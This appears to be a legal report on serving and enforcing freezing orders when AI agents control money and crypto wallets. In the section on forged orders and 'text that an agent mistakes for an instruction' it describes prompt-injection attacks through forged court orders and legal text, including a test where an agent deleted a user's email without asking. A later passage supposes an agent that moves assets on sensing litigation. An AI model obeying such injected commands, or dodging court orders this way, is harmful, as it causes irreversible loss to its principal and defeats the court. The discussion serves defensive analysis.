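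Its position would have been better under the Commission's earlier proposal. The Law Commission (2024) provisionally proposed in its consultation that the applicant must prove that the respondent knew the order was binding and knew the facts that made the conduct a breach. The applicant would not have had to prove that the respondent knew the order's precise terms.

If the judge had not authorised service by email, Company R could argue that the applicant never served the order, and the claim of breach would fail regardless of what the agent had read.

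A third party does not breach the order, so its conduct would presumably fall under what the Commission calls general contempt. General contempt requires an intention to interfere with the administration of justice in more than a trivial way, and the Commission decided that recklessness should not be enough. A bank whose software misfiled a notification would have a good defence. Even Eveleigh LJ's extremely indifferent bank might escape liability, unless the judge inferred from its indifference that it meant to obstruct the court.

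The recommendations are not law, and the government has to decide whether to adopt them. The Commission presents its test for breach mostly as a restatement of existing law, so lawyers may cite it in the meantime in arguments about what that law requires.

### Service through a chat box

A federal case in California shows how a judge can find actual notice when the defendant has no office. In September 2022, the U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued Ooki DAO over a platform for trading cryptocurrency derivatives. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group whose members usually hold tokens and vote on how to run software on a blockchain. The CFTC alleged that the platform's founders had handed it to the DAO to put it beyond regulators' reach.

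The DAO had no address and no officer who could accept documents, so the CFTC sent its papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them on the DAO's online forum. Four outside groups objected, arguing among other things that the DAO was a technology that nobody could sue and that the CFTC should have served individual members. Judge William Orrick replied that people had controlled the software throughout, at first through a company and later by voting with tokens.

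In an *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (2022), dated 12 December, Orrick said the DAO clearly seemed to have actual notice, but he told the CFTC to serve the two founders too because they still held tokens. Eight days later, in the *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022), he accepted service through the chat box and forum, holding that it was reasonably calculated to give notice, as California law requires. He also listed evidence that the papers had reached people. Members had discussed the lawsuit on the forum, the DAO's Twitter account had mentioned it, and there had been a vote on how to respond. He thought no single fact proved notice, but together they were more than enough.

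The members' reaction to the posting was therefore important evidence. If an AI agent had answered the chat box and no member had reacted, the CFTC could still have argued that its method of service was sensible, but it would have had little evidence that anyone knew. The case also concerned papers starting a lawsuit, for which the American test is whether the method of service was likely to work. In a contempt application, what actually happened matters more.

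### Tokens sent to wallets

A victim who knows only a thief's wallet address can send the court papers to the wallet. The sender creates a token containing a link to the papers, usually a non-fungible token or NFT (a unique entry on a blockchain), and sends it to the address. Akin Gump's *When Airdrop?* describes an order under New York law that treated such a token as valid service on whoever controlled the address. The firm points out that the controller cannot stop the token from arriving. The token's arrival establishes delivery, but the controller may never look at it.

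In 2024 an American bankruptcy court also allowed service on anonymous wallet holders by airdropping NFTs. According to Baker McKenzie's *Bankruptcy Court Permits Service of Process by Airdropping NFTs* (2024), the court compared this to service by email, which judges allow when facts suggest that the recipient will see the message. Cointelegraph's *Singapore court authorizes freeze order attached to wallets as soulbound NFT* reports that a Singapore court let investigators attach a freezing order to wallets as a token that the recipient cannot transfer. An exchange or counterparty that checks the wallet's history might then see the order too.

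In a 2023 case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Florida, claimant Blum served papers by NFT and WhatsApp. The defendant he knew as Mia Tara replied "Who are you?" within about a minute, and WhatsApp later marked the documents as read. Before AI agents became common, such a reply and read receipt were good evidence that a person had seen something, but an agent that manages a messaging account can also reply within a minute and open every attachment.

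Even a reply from a large business may show only that the order arrived. *Wilden v Person Unknown* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026) concerns a German businessman who lost cryptocurrency to a fraudster. On 17 March 2026 a judge granted a freezing order against the fraudster and a disclosure order against the exchange Huobi. Huobi emailed that the claimant should contact the police, and did not comply. The reply makes it very hard for Huobi to deny receiving the order, but it does not show whether anyone with authority to act on the order had read it.

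The largest recent order against unidentified wallet holders followed the theft of about $1.5 billion of ether from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. In August 2026 Bybit (2026) announced that it had sued North Korea, its intelligence agency and the Lazarus hacking group in Washington, D.C., and had obtained a preliminary injunction. The injunction bars transfers of identified stolen assets, and the defendants include unnamed people and entities "holding or moving" the funds, as Gulf News' *Bybit sues North Korea and Lazarus Group over $1.5 billion crypto hack* also reports. Bybit's announcement does not describe how these unnamed defendants are to be notified.

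If an AI agent controls one of the wallets, the defendant is the person or company for whom it holds the assets. Sending a token to that wallet might be the only practical way to reach the defendant, but it would not show whether they knew about the injunction when the agent next moved the coins.

### Five deliveries to Company R and its provider

The order is genuine in each of the following cases, though the recipient may have no easy way to tell. Company R's agent makes a forbidden transfer shortly after the order arrives.

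#### An email that only the agent reads

The applicant's lawyers email the order to an address that Company R uses for invoices. If the judge authorised service at that address, *Cuciurean* gives the applicant a good argument that the company is liable even though no human opened the email. The directors' honest ignorance would then be a reason for a low penalty.

If the judge did not authorise this form of service, the applicant would have to persuade the court to dispense with personal service and treat the company as knowing what the agent read. That argument is stronger if the company used the agent to handle legal correspondence. It is unnecessary if the agent put the order in a daily summary that a director read. A director who had already heard from the applicant's lawyers and chose not to open the summary would struggle to plead ignorance.

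#### An order on a web page

While comparing suppliers' prices, the agent opens a news site that reproduces the order. Nobody sent the order to Company R, and the agent was not looking for legal documents. This is the weakest case for saying the company knew about the order, because people and companies do not know everything on the websites they visit, and software may load hundreds of pages for one task.

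The position would be different if the judge had authorised service by publication on that page, or if a bank used an agent to search court websites for orders against its customers. The bank would have set up the search to learn about such orders, so it could hardly say that a result did not give it notice until an employee looked at it. Even so, an applicant accusing the bank of contempt would have to prove that it wilfully helped with the transfer, which would be difficult if no employee had seen the result.

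#### A token in the wallet

The applicant sends an NFT with a link to the order to Company R's Ethereum address. Wallets receive many unwanted tokens, some of which lead to fraudulent sites, and a sensible company may have told its agent to ignore them all. If the agent did so, the company would know at most that another unsolicited token had arrived.

A judge is unlikely to authorise this method for Company R, which has a name and a registered office where the applicant can deliver the order. If a judge did authorise it, the company's policy of ignoring tokens would not undo the service, though it could help explain why nobody acted. The token would not notify the maker of the wallet software, which does not receive what users' wallets receive.

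#### A message from a counterparty's agent

A supplier's AI agent refuses a payment from Company R's agent and writes that a court has frozen Company R's assets. The supplier has no official role in the case, and its agent does not attach the order.

Informal news of an order can count as notice. In *Ex parte Langley* (1879), two men went ahead with a sale after being told by telegram that a court had stopped it. The Court of Appeal accepted that a telegram could give sufficient notice, but it did not punish the men, because they had honestly believed there was no such order. If one of Company R's directors reads the supplier's message, the company has reason to check before it pays anyone else. If the message passes only between the two agents, the applicant faces the same difficulty as with the email and has weaker evidence. The message may not even identify the court or the maximum sum.

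#### A letter to the provider's legal department

The applicant sends the order by letter to the company that hosts the agent, and an in-house lawyer reads it the same morning. The company now knows of the order, because dealing with such letters is the lawyer's job. If the letter also identifies the account and the transfer that the applicant fears, the lawyer knows enough to ask an engineer to suspend the agent.

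If the lawyer passes the letter on at 10.00 and the transfer takes place at 10.20, while the engineer is still looking for the account, the provider's failure to stop it is not wilful. The provider has a much weaker defence if the lawyer decides that the matter can wait until next week. Its position would be no worse if engineers who had not heard of the order saw the transfer on a monitoring screen, because of the rule against combining innocent people's knowledge.

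The letter does not put Company R on notice, because the provider is a supplier and ordinarily has no authority to receive court documents for the company. If the provider forwards the letter to a director, Company R knows of the order once the director reads the letter. If the provider instead puts the letter into the agent's instructions, the agent is the only recipient at Company R.

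## Finding an order and telling a real one from a forgery

In each of the five deliveries to Company R the order was genuine, but the company's agent could not have looked it up to confirm this. England, Australia, Hong Kong and the United States appear to have no public register of private freezing orders. American federal courts do put their case files online, where anyone can usually find an injunction for a small fee unless the judge has sealed it. Governments, by contrast, publish their sanctions lists so that banks can check every customer against them.

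### Where traces of an order appear

Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025) lists public records that creditors can search for an English debtor's assets: the Land Registry, the insolvency register and Companies House, where companies file accounts and the names of their directors. None of them is meant to record freezing orders. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys warns that company filings can also be out of date, because changes in shareholdings take time to reach the public record. England also has a register of money judgments, but courts make most freezing orders before any judgment.

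Land is the main exception. A court that freezes a respondent's house can also order HM Land Registry, which records who owns land, to enter a restriction on the title. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 19* explains that a restriction can stop the registration of a later sale or mortgage. A buyer who checks the title will see the restriction. Scotland has a public Register of Inhibitions, which names people whom a creditor has barred from selling their land, sometimes before judgment. Neither record would help with Company R, whose assets are money and ether.

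The closest thing England has to a register of freezing orders is the judiciary's website. When a judge sits in private, court rules require the order to be published there unless the judge directs otherwise. The Ministry of Justice's model order has an optional sentence that delays publication until after 4.30 p.m. on the return date, so an order may be in force for a week or two before it appears. An agent that searches the site will find some orders, but finding none is only weak evidence that no order exists.

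A search of the court's list of claims can also miss a genuine order, because the order may exist for a short time before the claim is issued. Under one of the model order's optional undertakings, the applicant promises to issue a claim form "as soon as practicable" after the hearing.

### Why the order starts out secret

The delay is deliberate. The model order's heading describes the judge as "sitting in private", and an optional sentence records that the interests of justice required this. Early publication would defeat the order's purpose, because Company R could have its agent check the website every minute and move the ether as soon as an entry appeared. It would also be unfair to a respondent who had done nothing wrong, because a lender that saw the entry might withdraw its credit at once, even though the judge had heard only the applicant's side.

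People therefore learn of the order from copies sent by the applicant's lawyers. The applicant undertakes to tell anyone it has reasonable grounds to think may act on the order when it ends, but this does not cover people the applicant has never heard of. A supplier whose agent learned of the order from another company's agent might keep refusing Company R's business for months after the court had discharged the order. So a recipient needs to check both that a judge made the order and that it is still in force.

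### Brazil's court-to-bank system

Brazilian judges send freezing instructions to banks through an electronic system called SISBAJUD. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts' administration, runs it with the central bank as intermediary. SISBAJUD replaced BacenJud, whose first version the central bank created in 2001, according to the CNJ's *Sistema de Busca de Ativos do Poder Judiciário (SISBAJUD)*.

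The CNJ's *Portaria nº 3, de 14 de outubro de 2024* (2024) requires judges to use the system for orders to any institution that the central bank has authorised, with a few exceptions, such as an urgent order during an outage. Only judges and court staff can log in, so a private creditor has to ask a judge. The blocking procedure follows a provision of Brazil's civil procedure code on enforcing debts, so the typical creditor is further along in the case than an English applicant still waiting for trial.

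The CNJ's *Manual Básico* (2026) describes how a block works:

1. The judge or an authorised assistant fills in a form with the case number, the creditor's name, the debtor's taxpayer number and the amount. The system displays the name that belongs to the taxpayer number, so the user can spot a mistyped digit.
2. The judge files the order, which receives a 14-digit protocol number. The system looks up the taxpayer number in a central bank register that shows which institutions have that person as a customer.
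3. At 13.00 and 20.00 on working days, the institutions receive text files with one instruction on each line.
4. Within two hours, each institution finds the accounts under that taxpayer number and stops money from leaving them.
5. The institution replies with a code for the result, by 19.00 for the first file and by noon on the next working day for the second.
6. The judge can then release the money or have it moved to a court account.

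Every line of the file has the same layout, so a bank's software does not have to interpret legal prose. Each line has fields for the court, the time of filing, the amount and whether the bank may freeze money in an account that receives a salary. The field for the judge always contains "JUIZ DE DIREITO", which just means "judge". A bank therefore has no name or signature to check, and relies on the channel through which the order came.

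By default, a block covers only what is in the accounts when the bank carries it out. The CNJ is adding an option that will also cover new deposits for up to a year. CNJ's *Portaria SEP n. 2/2026, de 8 de abril de 2026* (2026) approved the manual, and institutions have 18 months from publication to adapt their systems, so several features it describes do not work yet.

#### How the matching goes wrong

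Matching by taxpayer number avoids confusion between people with the same name. For a company, banks normally search by the first eight digits of the number, which cover all its branches, though the judge can limit the search to one branch by using all 14. The search works the same way whether a person or an AI agent operates the account, because the number is the owner's.

This method misses assets held in someone else's name. If a debtor appears in the records only as another customer's representative, the bank replies that the debtor is not a customer. An English order can cover such an account under the control test. SISBAJUD will find the account only if the judge already suspects its holder and enters that person's number as well.

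The system can also block too much, because if a debtor has money at several banks, each may block the full amount. A debtor can reduce this risk by registering a single account for blocks, which the system then uses by default.

If the system rejects a bank's reply, the court cannot tell whether the bank froze anything. The system rejects the whole reply file if its structure is wrong, or individual records if their contents are invalid. The judge can then repeat the order, in which case the bank must report what it did the first time, or cancel it, in which case the bank must undo any block it made.

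#### Cryptoassets and leaked data

The CNJ's regulation does not mention cryptoassets. It covers assets that an authorised institution manages or holds for customers, which might include coins at an exchange if the central bank had authorised it. The regulation does not cover a self-custodied wallet because no institution is there to receive the file.

Connecting every court to every bank also creates a target for attackers. The local news site Itabira Online reported that on 20 and 21 July 2025, someone improperly accessed data on 11,003,398 Pix keys, identifiers for Brazil's instant payment system, through SISBAJUD. The data included names, taxpayer numbers and account numbers, but not passwords or balances.

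### The European Account Preservation Order

Since 2017 a private creditor in most EU countries has been able to ask a court to freeze a debtor's bank account in another member state. Denmark does not take part, and the United Kingdom never did. The debtor gets no warning. The application, the order and the bank's reply all use standard forms, but the scheme does not connect courts directly to every bank as SISBAJUD does.

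The bank looks for the account using the debtor's details in the order. If those details do not identify an account with certainty, the bank must get the account number from a national authority where the order allows this, and otherwise must not freeze the account. This rule protects strangers' money, but some debtors will escape the freeze as a result. The bank must normally report what it has frozen within three working days. The order covers only money in bank accounts, not cryptoassets.

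### Forged orders

An English freezing order is fairly easy to imitate. The model order is public, and a forger can add a real judge's name, a plausible claim number and a law firm's letterhead. Court rules allow the court to seal a document by printing a facsimile of its seal, which anyone with a genuine order can copy.

People have already used forged orders to get businesses to act. *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)* (2021), by the American law professor Eugene Volokh, describes dozens sent to Google and other companies to have unwelcome web pages removed. One forger, the head of a New York sapphire business, had copied a judge's signature and received nine months in prison in 2018. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses and phone numbers to hackers who posed as police officers with urgent legal requests.

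Even in a secure court system, someone may break in and forge an order. In January 2023 a hacker got into a CNJ database and planted a false warrant for the arrest of Alexandre de Moraes, a judge of Brazil's Supreme Court. That database was not SISBAJUD, but the CNJ has prepared for the same problem there. A judge can issue a special type of order that annuls fraudulent ones. A bank that suspects fraud must contact the issuing court and the system's managing committee outside the system, which is sensible because an intruder might be able to answer messages sent inside it.

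A thief could send Company R's agent a forged freezing order adapted from the model order. Paragraph 14 of the model order lets the respondent end the order by paying money into court, and the thief could give their own bank account as the court's. The thief could also use the disclosure order in paragraph 11 to learn where the company's money is. A rival might send a forgery just to make the company miss its payroll, and would need to fool the agent for only a day or so.

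The model order does not require the respondent to pay the applicant or to send coins to a "safe" wallet. Judges sometimes make separate orders of that kind, so such a demand does not prove that an order is forged, but it is a very good reason to check.

Forging permission to move frozen assets is just as easy as forging a freezing order. Company R, or someone who has stolen its credentials, could send the bank's agent a forged letter stating that the court has discharged the order or that the applicant's lawyers have agreed to a transfer under paragraph 10. People may be less suspicious of these letters because they bring good news, but the letters need the same checks as the order itself.

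### Text that an agent mistakes for an instruction

A language model receives its principal's instructions and the documents it has to read as one body of text, so it may mistake a command in a forged order for an instruction from its principal. A clerk who opened the same order would at least know that it came from outside the company. A court order is an especially good disguise for a prompt injection because real orders also consist of commands and threaten punishment for disobedience.

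Some tests suggest that AI agents can be misled by false claims of authority. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025), Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one test, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's email without asking. The percentages are out of date because newer models have replaced the one Anthropic tested. In the same year, the security company Pangea hid instructions in legal text such as disclaimers and copyright notices, a method it called LegalPwn. Some AI tools then described malicious code as safe.

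When the agent controls money, the same weakness can cause an irreversible loss. Mao and colleagues identified 12 routes by which a failure in one part of a financial agent causes harm in another, for example when a prompt injection leads to an unauthorised transfer of tokens. They looked for cases in which the attack would bypass the second part's defences. For instance, a wallet may check that a signature is valid, but the signature on an injected transfer is valid because the agent made it. The evidence for these routes is uneven, and they describe three as more speculative.

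No one appears to have published a test of how AI agents respond to forged freezing orders. But the existing results show that it is unsafe to let the model that reads an order decide alone whether the order is genuine, because the forger writes the text that the model bases its decision on.

### How to check an order

The most reliable check is to contact the applicant's lawyers and the court using details that did not come from the document. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, keeps a public register of law firms. Someone at Company R can find the firm there, call its main number and ask for the lawyer named in the order. A web search is less safe because fraudsters copy law firms' websites, and an AI agent might mistake a copy for the real site.

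The model order lists telephone numbers and email addresses for the High Court's listing offices. A forger can replace these, so anyone checking an order should take the telephone number from the government's website and quote the claim number when calling. The offices are open only from 10 a.m. to 4.30 p.m. on weekdays, so on a Friday evening the applicant's lawyers may be the only people who can confirm an order. They must include their out-of-hours telephone numbers in it.

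The document itself can contain clues:

- **The judge.** In the High Court, an Insolvency and Companies Court judge cannot grant a freezing order. In the County Court, only a specially authorised circuit judge can.
- **The footnotes.** The model has explanatory footnotes, but the applicant must give the court a copy without them for sealing and service. An order that still has them is not the version the court should have sealed.
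- **The other papers.** The model's optional undertakings have the applicant send the respondent the evidence, a note or transcript of the hearing and the claim form. Company R should therefore expect more than a bare order. A bank or other third party may receive only the order.

These clues can expose a careless forger, but a careful one will get them right. A missing seal does not prove forgery, because the applicant's lawyers may send out an unsealed copy within an hour of the hearing.

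A digital signature is much harder to forge than a printed seal. The court would sign the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the holder of the secret key had signed it and that nobody had altered it since. But the signature would still be valid after a judge had discharged the order, so the recipient would need another way to find out whether the order was in force. Anyone who stole the court's key could also sign forgeries.

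### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents receive 1,000 purported orders, of which 100 are genuine, and the company's check passes 98% of the genuine orders and 5% of the forgeries. These figures are invented, but a company with a public email address might well receive many more forgeries than real orders.

| | Passes the check | Fails the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine orders | 98 | 2 | 100 |
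| Forged orders | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 143 | 857 | 1,000 |

If a check passes 98% of genuine orders and 5% of forgeries, and only 100 of 1,000 orders are genuine, it will pass 98 genuine orders and 45 forgeries. About 31% of the orders it accepts will be forged, because forgeries far outnumber genuine orders. If 500 of the 1,000 were genuine, the check would pass 490 genuine orders and 25 forgeries, and only about 5% of the accepted orders would be forged. A company can therefore reduce the share of forgeries among the orders it accepts, without changing its check, by giving courts and lawyers a dedicated address that attracts fewer forgeries.

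A second check helps more. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that when safeguards fail independently, the chance of getting past all of them is the product of the chances of getting past each. With an equally good second check, a forgery has a 0.25% chance of passing both. About two forgeries and 96 genuine orders would then pass, so roughly 2% of the accepted orders would be false. However, about four genuine orders would fail instead of two.

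This calculation works only if the checks are independent. If one agent rings the number printed on a forged order and another writes to the email address beside it, the forger can answer both. Two copies of the same language model may also make the same mistake about the same document.

A genuine order still applies even if it fails the company's checks. If the company wrongly rejects it, the frozen assets can be moved, so the company should call the court after a failed check rather than delete the email.

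### Registers and orders that software can read

A public register that software could search by company name would let banks and agents find orders without waiting for a letter. Publishing entries immediately would warn the respondent, but holding them back until after the return date would make the register useless in the first week or two, when surprise matters most. Restricting it to banks and exchanges would reduce the risk of a leak, but thousands of organisations would still need access, and one security failure can expose a lot of data, as the July 2025 incident in Brazil showed.

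A narrower service would let someone who already has an order enter its reference number and learn whether the court made it and whether it is still in force. Nobody could search by name, so the service would not warn a respondent who had not yet received the order. Singapore's courts already issue some orders with a code that recipients can check on an official website. Such a service would do a lot to prevent forgery, but an agent would have to find the official website without relying on the order, because a forged order could carry a code that leads to a fake website.

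Courts could also publish the main terms of an order as data, including the respondent's company number, the maximum sum, any known wallet addresses and the date of the next hearing. Software could then match the order to an account much as SISBAJUD does. Other terms would be difficult to express this way, because no data field can settle whether a payment is in the "ordinary and proper course of business", or whether Company R controls coins that belong to a subsidiary. If the data and the wording of the order differed, a judge would presumably enforce the wording.

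Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register AI agents instead of court orders. Each registered agent would be tied to an identified person or company and to legal documents that software can apply. Before the agent acted, a separate program would check the proposed act against those documents and could allow it, deny it or refer it to a responsible person. The documents could include a clause that gives effect to court decisions in force at that moment.

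If this worked, a freezing order against Company R could stop its agent from sending the ether even if nobody at the company had read the order. A court would also know which company was behind the agent, which would have helped the CFTC's lawyers when they were trying to serve Ooki DAO. However, the paper proposes a design and leaves practical testing for later. Its authors also accept that a clause written in advance can leave out something that turns out to matter.

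AULA would be least effective against the respondents applicants fear most, those who want to hide assets. Under the proposal, banks and other businesses could refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but the Ethereum network will process a properly signed transfer from anyone. These respondents could run an unregistered agent with its own wallet and send the ether to someone who did not care about registration. Honest companies would mostly comply with an order anyway once they knew about it.

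Automatic enforcement would also make a mistaken or forged order more damaging. In AULA, a program that learns from past decisions may reduce what an agent is allowed to do but may never increase it. This is a good defence against theft, but a forger could still paralyse a company by getting its agent restricted. Blycha and colleagues recognise that restricting an agent wrongly can put its principal in breach of contract, and they would limit how far the program may restrict it. A forged order also comes without an applicant's undertaking in damages, so the company would have to find the forger or try to recover its loss from whoever ran the system.

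## How fast assets move and how fast an order can be served

A genuine order that every recipient accepts can still arrive after the money has gone. Company R's agent could transfer the ether in seconds, while an applicant may need weeks to get an order to anyone who can block a transfer.

### The stages of an application

The applicant has to discover the loss and find out where the assets went. Lawyers then put the evidence into a sworn affidavit and draft the order from the Ministry of Justice's model. They have to find a judge and get the court to seal the order before they can send it to banks and exchanges, whose staff must locate and block the accounts.

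Judges can act quickly. In 1975 the Court of Appeal granted the first freezing order two days after Donaldson J had refused it. A High Court duty judge can hear an urgent application by telephone or video at night or at a weekend, though the applicant must explain why it cannot wait for the next working day. The lawyers need not wait for the court to seal the order, because they can send out an unsealed copy within an hour of the hearing.

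It is harder to say how long recipients take to act. In the Customs case, the money left Barclays about two hours after each fax, and Brazilian banks have two hours to act on a file from SISBAJUD. An exchange outside the court's practical reach may do nothing, as the German businessman Stephen Wilden found after he obtained orders against a fraudster and the exchange company Huobi.

### *Wilden* as a worked case

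*Stephen Wilden v Person Unknown and Huobi Global S.A* (Vassall-Adams, 2026) gives most of the dates. On 1 December 2025 a caller using the name Brian Smith offered to recover bitcoin that Wilden had lost when a trading platform closed. Over the next eight weeks Wilden bought more bitcoin and sent about 32.5 coins, worth almost €2.6 million, to wallets that Smith controlled. On 26 January his password stopped working and Smith stopped replying.

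Investigators followed the coins through 49 transfers and several pooled wallets to HTX, an exchange that Huobi is believed to own. Their report is dated Sunday 15 March. On Tuesday 17 March, Obi J granted a proprietary and worldwide freezing order against Smith, and a disclosure order requiring Huobi to provide information that could identify him.

The US case in which the claimant Blum served papers by NFT, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *John J. Blum v. Defendant 1*, allows a comparison:

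| | *Wilden* | *Blum* |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers to the fraudster | 1 December 2025 to 26 January 2026 | 17 March to 21 April 2023 |
| First order | 17 March 2026 | 13 December 2023 |
| Service | Date not stated | 18 December 2023 |
| Hearing after notice | 14 May 2026 | 22 December 2023 |
| Decision to continue the order | 5 June 2026 | 23 December 2023 |
| Days from last transfer to first order | 50 | 236 |

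In both cases most of the time had passed before a judge was involved. Wilden's affidavit exhibited the tracing report, so he cannot have completed his evidence before 15 March, and he got his order two days later. Vassall-Adams does not say when Wilden hired lawyers or investigators, or when he applied, so the earlier 48 days may include tracing, looking for a lawyer and deciding what to do.

After the order, Wilden's difficulty was getting the defendants to cooperate rather than acting quickly. He served both, but Smith did not respond, and Huobi had still not complied with the disclosure order by the return hearing, 58 days after the first hearing. Vassall-Adams called Huobi's failure to engage "wholly unreasonable". He continued the freezing order, allowed service by email because Huobi's location was unclear, and awarded Wilden his full costs of £60,993.91 against both defendants.

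It is unclear whether the bitcoin was still at Huobi by then. Reed Smith point out that the judgment does not record whether the exchange had moved it into a pooled wallet, the problem that defeated the claimant in *Piroozzadeh*. Huobi did not attend the hearing, so it did not raise the point. A quicker application would have reached Huobi sooner but would not have made it cooperate.

### How quickly the money goes

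A UK bank transfer through the Faster Payments system usually arrives within seconds, day or night, and Singapore has a similar system. Ethereum processes a new batch of transactions about every 12 seconds. Company R could empty both accounts and the wallet within a few minutes, unless one of its banks held a payment for checks.

Most measurements of how quickly thieves move cryptoassets come from firms that sell tracing or compliance tools, so they have a commercial interest in the results. One of these firms, Global Ledger, studied 255 hacks for its *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026). The fastest thief began moving the stolen funds within two seconds, and in about 76% of cases the funds moved before anyone had publicly reported the hack. The firm's earlier study of 119 hacks in the first half of 2025 found that one in four thieves had finished laundering the money before the public knew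 about the hack, according to GCFFC's *Global Ledger Publishes First-Ever Industry Report on Money Laundering Timing* (2025).

*Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026) contains Global Ledger's newest figures, which cover 224 publicly disclosed hacks. It gives the average time from the hack to its public disclosure, and from disclosure to the first deposit the firm could identify at an exchange, a similar service or a mixer (a service that pools many people's coins to hide where they came from).

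| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hack to disclosure | 37.2 hours | 17.7 hours |
| Disclosure to first identified deposit | 50.8 hours | 75.5 hours |
| Sum of the two | 88.0 hours | 93.2 hours |

Sypalo and Syrotin suggest that earlier disclosure may be pressuring attackers to wait longer before using an exchange. But if the averages cover the same hacks, the time from theft to deposit grew by only about five hours, and most of the extra time between disclosure and deposit came from earlier disclosure.

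An applicant who takes a week will therefore often be too late to stop the first deposit, but may still find something to freeze. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, reports from Global Ledger's data that hackers took an average of 10.6 days to reach their final deposit points in the second half of 2025. Global Ledger also found that about half of the funds stolen in 2025 remained unspent. Victims got back only 10.86% of the stolen value in the first half of 2026, up from 4.6% a year earlier.

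These figures are a poor guide to how fast ordinary respondents move assets. A hacker expects to be pursued and plans how to move the assets before stealing them, whereas a company that has failed to pay a bill has no reason to hurry until it suspects that a freezing order is coming. No one appears to have measured how quickly such companies move their assets once they suspect an order.

### How long a stablecoin issuer takes

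An issuer can block an address without waiting for its owner, so asking the issuer may be the applicant's quickest option. The blockchain records when the freeze took effect but not when the police or a court asked for it, so researchers have had to measure other delays.

Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* covers 11,085 freezes by Tether on the Ethereum and Tron blockchains up to 12 August 2026. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, measured the time from an address first receiving Tether coins to the freeze, and the share of the money received that had left by then:

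| Time from first receipt to freeze | Gone on Ethereum | Gone on Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

Bitquery's figures support a weaker claim than its conclusion that Tether's success depends almost entirely on how fast it acts. An address in use for six months has had more time to receive and spend money for ordinary reasons, so more of the money would have gone even if nobody was trying to escape a freeze. Tether may also have had no reason to suspect the address until the last day. In 2026, only about one freeze in five came within a week of when the address first received money.

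The delay inside Tether is easier to measure. AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* explains that several of the company's signatories must approve each freeze, which makes it harder for one person to freeze an address by mistake or maliciously. But the first signatory's proposal appears on the blockchain, where the owner of the address can see it before the others have signed.

*USDT Freeze 2026* (2026), by the compliance company BlockSec, covers 8,310 executed freeze proposals from November 2017 to February 2026. In 449 of these cases, roughly 5%, owners moved about $215.5 million between proposal and freeze. Half of these owners made their first transfer within 77 minutes of the proposal. The fastest took three seconds, and the largest escape moved $37.3 million in under four minutes. An applicant cannot infer from the 77-minute median how long Tether normally takes to carry out a freeze,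 because it measures only the owners' reaction time.

The issuer must first agree to act. Tether sometimes freezes coins at the request of the police without a court order. Circle, which issues USDC, says it acts only when a lawful process compels it. ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* quotes a Milwaukee detective who knew of more than a dozen cases in which Circle had refused a request or the court order had come too late. In one Wisconsin case, however, Circle froze about 381,000 USDC immediately after a court ordered it to. Circle may therefore act quickly on a court order but refuse a request made without one.

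### What an AI agent adds

Thieves reached these speeds without AI agents. An ordinary script can watch a blockchain and send a transfer when it detects a freeze proposal, and such a script probably carried out the three-second escape. An AI agent can take over decisions that used to wait for a person, but it cannot make a bank payment arrive sooner or speed up Ethereum.

An agent can keep making payments after the staff have gone home. Suppose the order reaches Company R's office on Friday evening and nobody opens it until Monday. If the agent spends £40,000 a day from the Singapore account, another £80,000 will have gone over the weekend. Those payments may be lawful, because they fall within the free amount, but they leave the applicant with less to enforce against. Software has made weekend payments for decades, but an agent can also make payments that previously needed a person's judgement,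 such as paying a new supplier it has chosen.

An agent could also divide money among hundreds of wallets and keep track of them all. Thieves already split and pool coins, as Smith did with Wilden's bitcoin. AI agents could plausibly make this easier or more common, but that has not yet been observed. Banks and regulated exchanges check their customers' identities, so an agent could not open accounts there as easily as it creates wallets.

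The most worrying possibility is an agent that reacts to signs of a lawsuit. Someone has to specify what triggers a script, but an agent that reads the company's email might infer from a demand letter, or a supplier's question about a dispute, that a freezing order was likely. It could then move assets before the applicant had seen a judge. Whether such a transfer is wrongful depends largely on its purpose. No reported freezing order case appears to involve an agent that did this.

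The same abilities could help applicants and banks. An agent could trace coins, prepare a first draft of the evidence or match an order to a customer's accounts at any hour. Any gain would probably be greatest in tracing and preparing evidence, because in *Wilden* there was little time to save in court. These benefits are also unmeasured. A lawyer would have to check the draft because of the duty of full and frank disclosure.

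### Holding large or unusual transfers

A compulsory pause before large transfers would give time to serve an order before the money moves. Since October 2024, UK law has let a bank hold a payment for up to four working days if it reasonably suspects that someone else's fraud led the customer to make it. This power does not apply when a respondent moves their own money to avoid a judgment.

Company R could set up a pause itself by keeping the ether in a smart contract that releases large sums only after 48 hours. The delay would lead to late payments and missed trades. If the pause applied only to individual transfers of £10,000 or more, an agent could easily avoid it by sending £250,000 in 26 smaller transfers. A limit on the day's total would prevent this, at least for a single wallet.

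The pause must also last longer than the applicant needs to act. A 48-hour pause would roughly have covered the time between Wilden's tracing report and his order, but not the seven weeks before the report. A pause does not help someone who learns they have been cheated only after it ends, and a respondent who wants to hide assets can use a wallet that has no pause.

### Asking an issuer or network to freeze coins

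*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examines 52 cases in which someone froze or paused all or part of a blockchain system, usually after a hack. The median response took about 30 minutes where a few keyholders could act and 60 to 90 minutes where a council had to agree. Where users had to vote, it took days or weeks.

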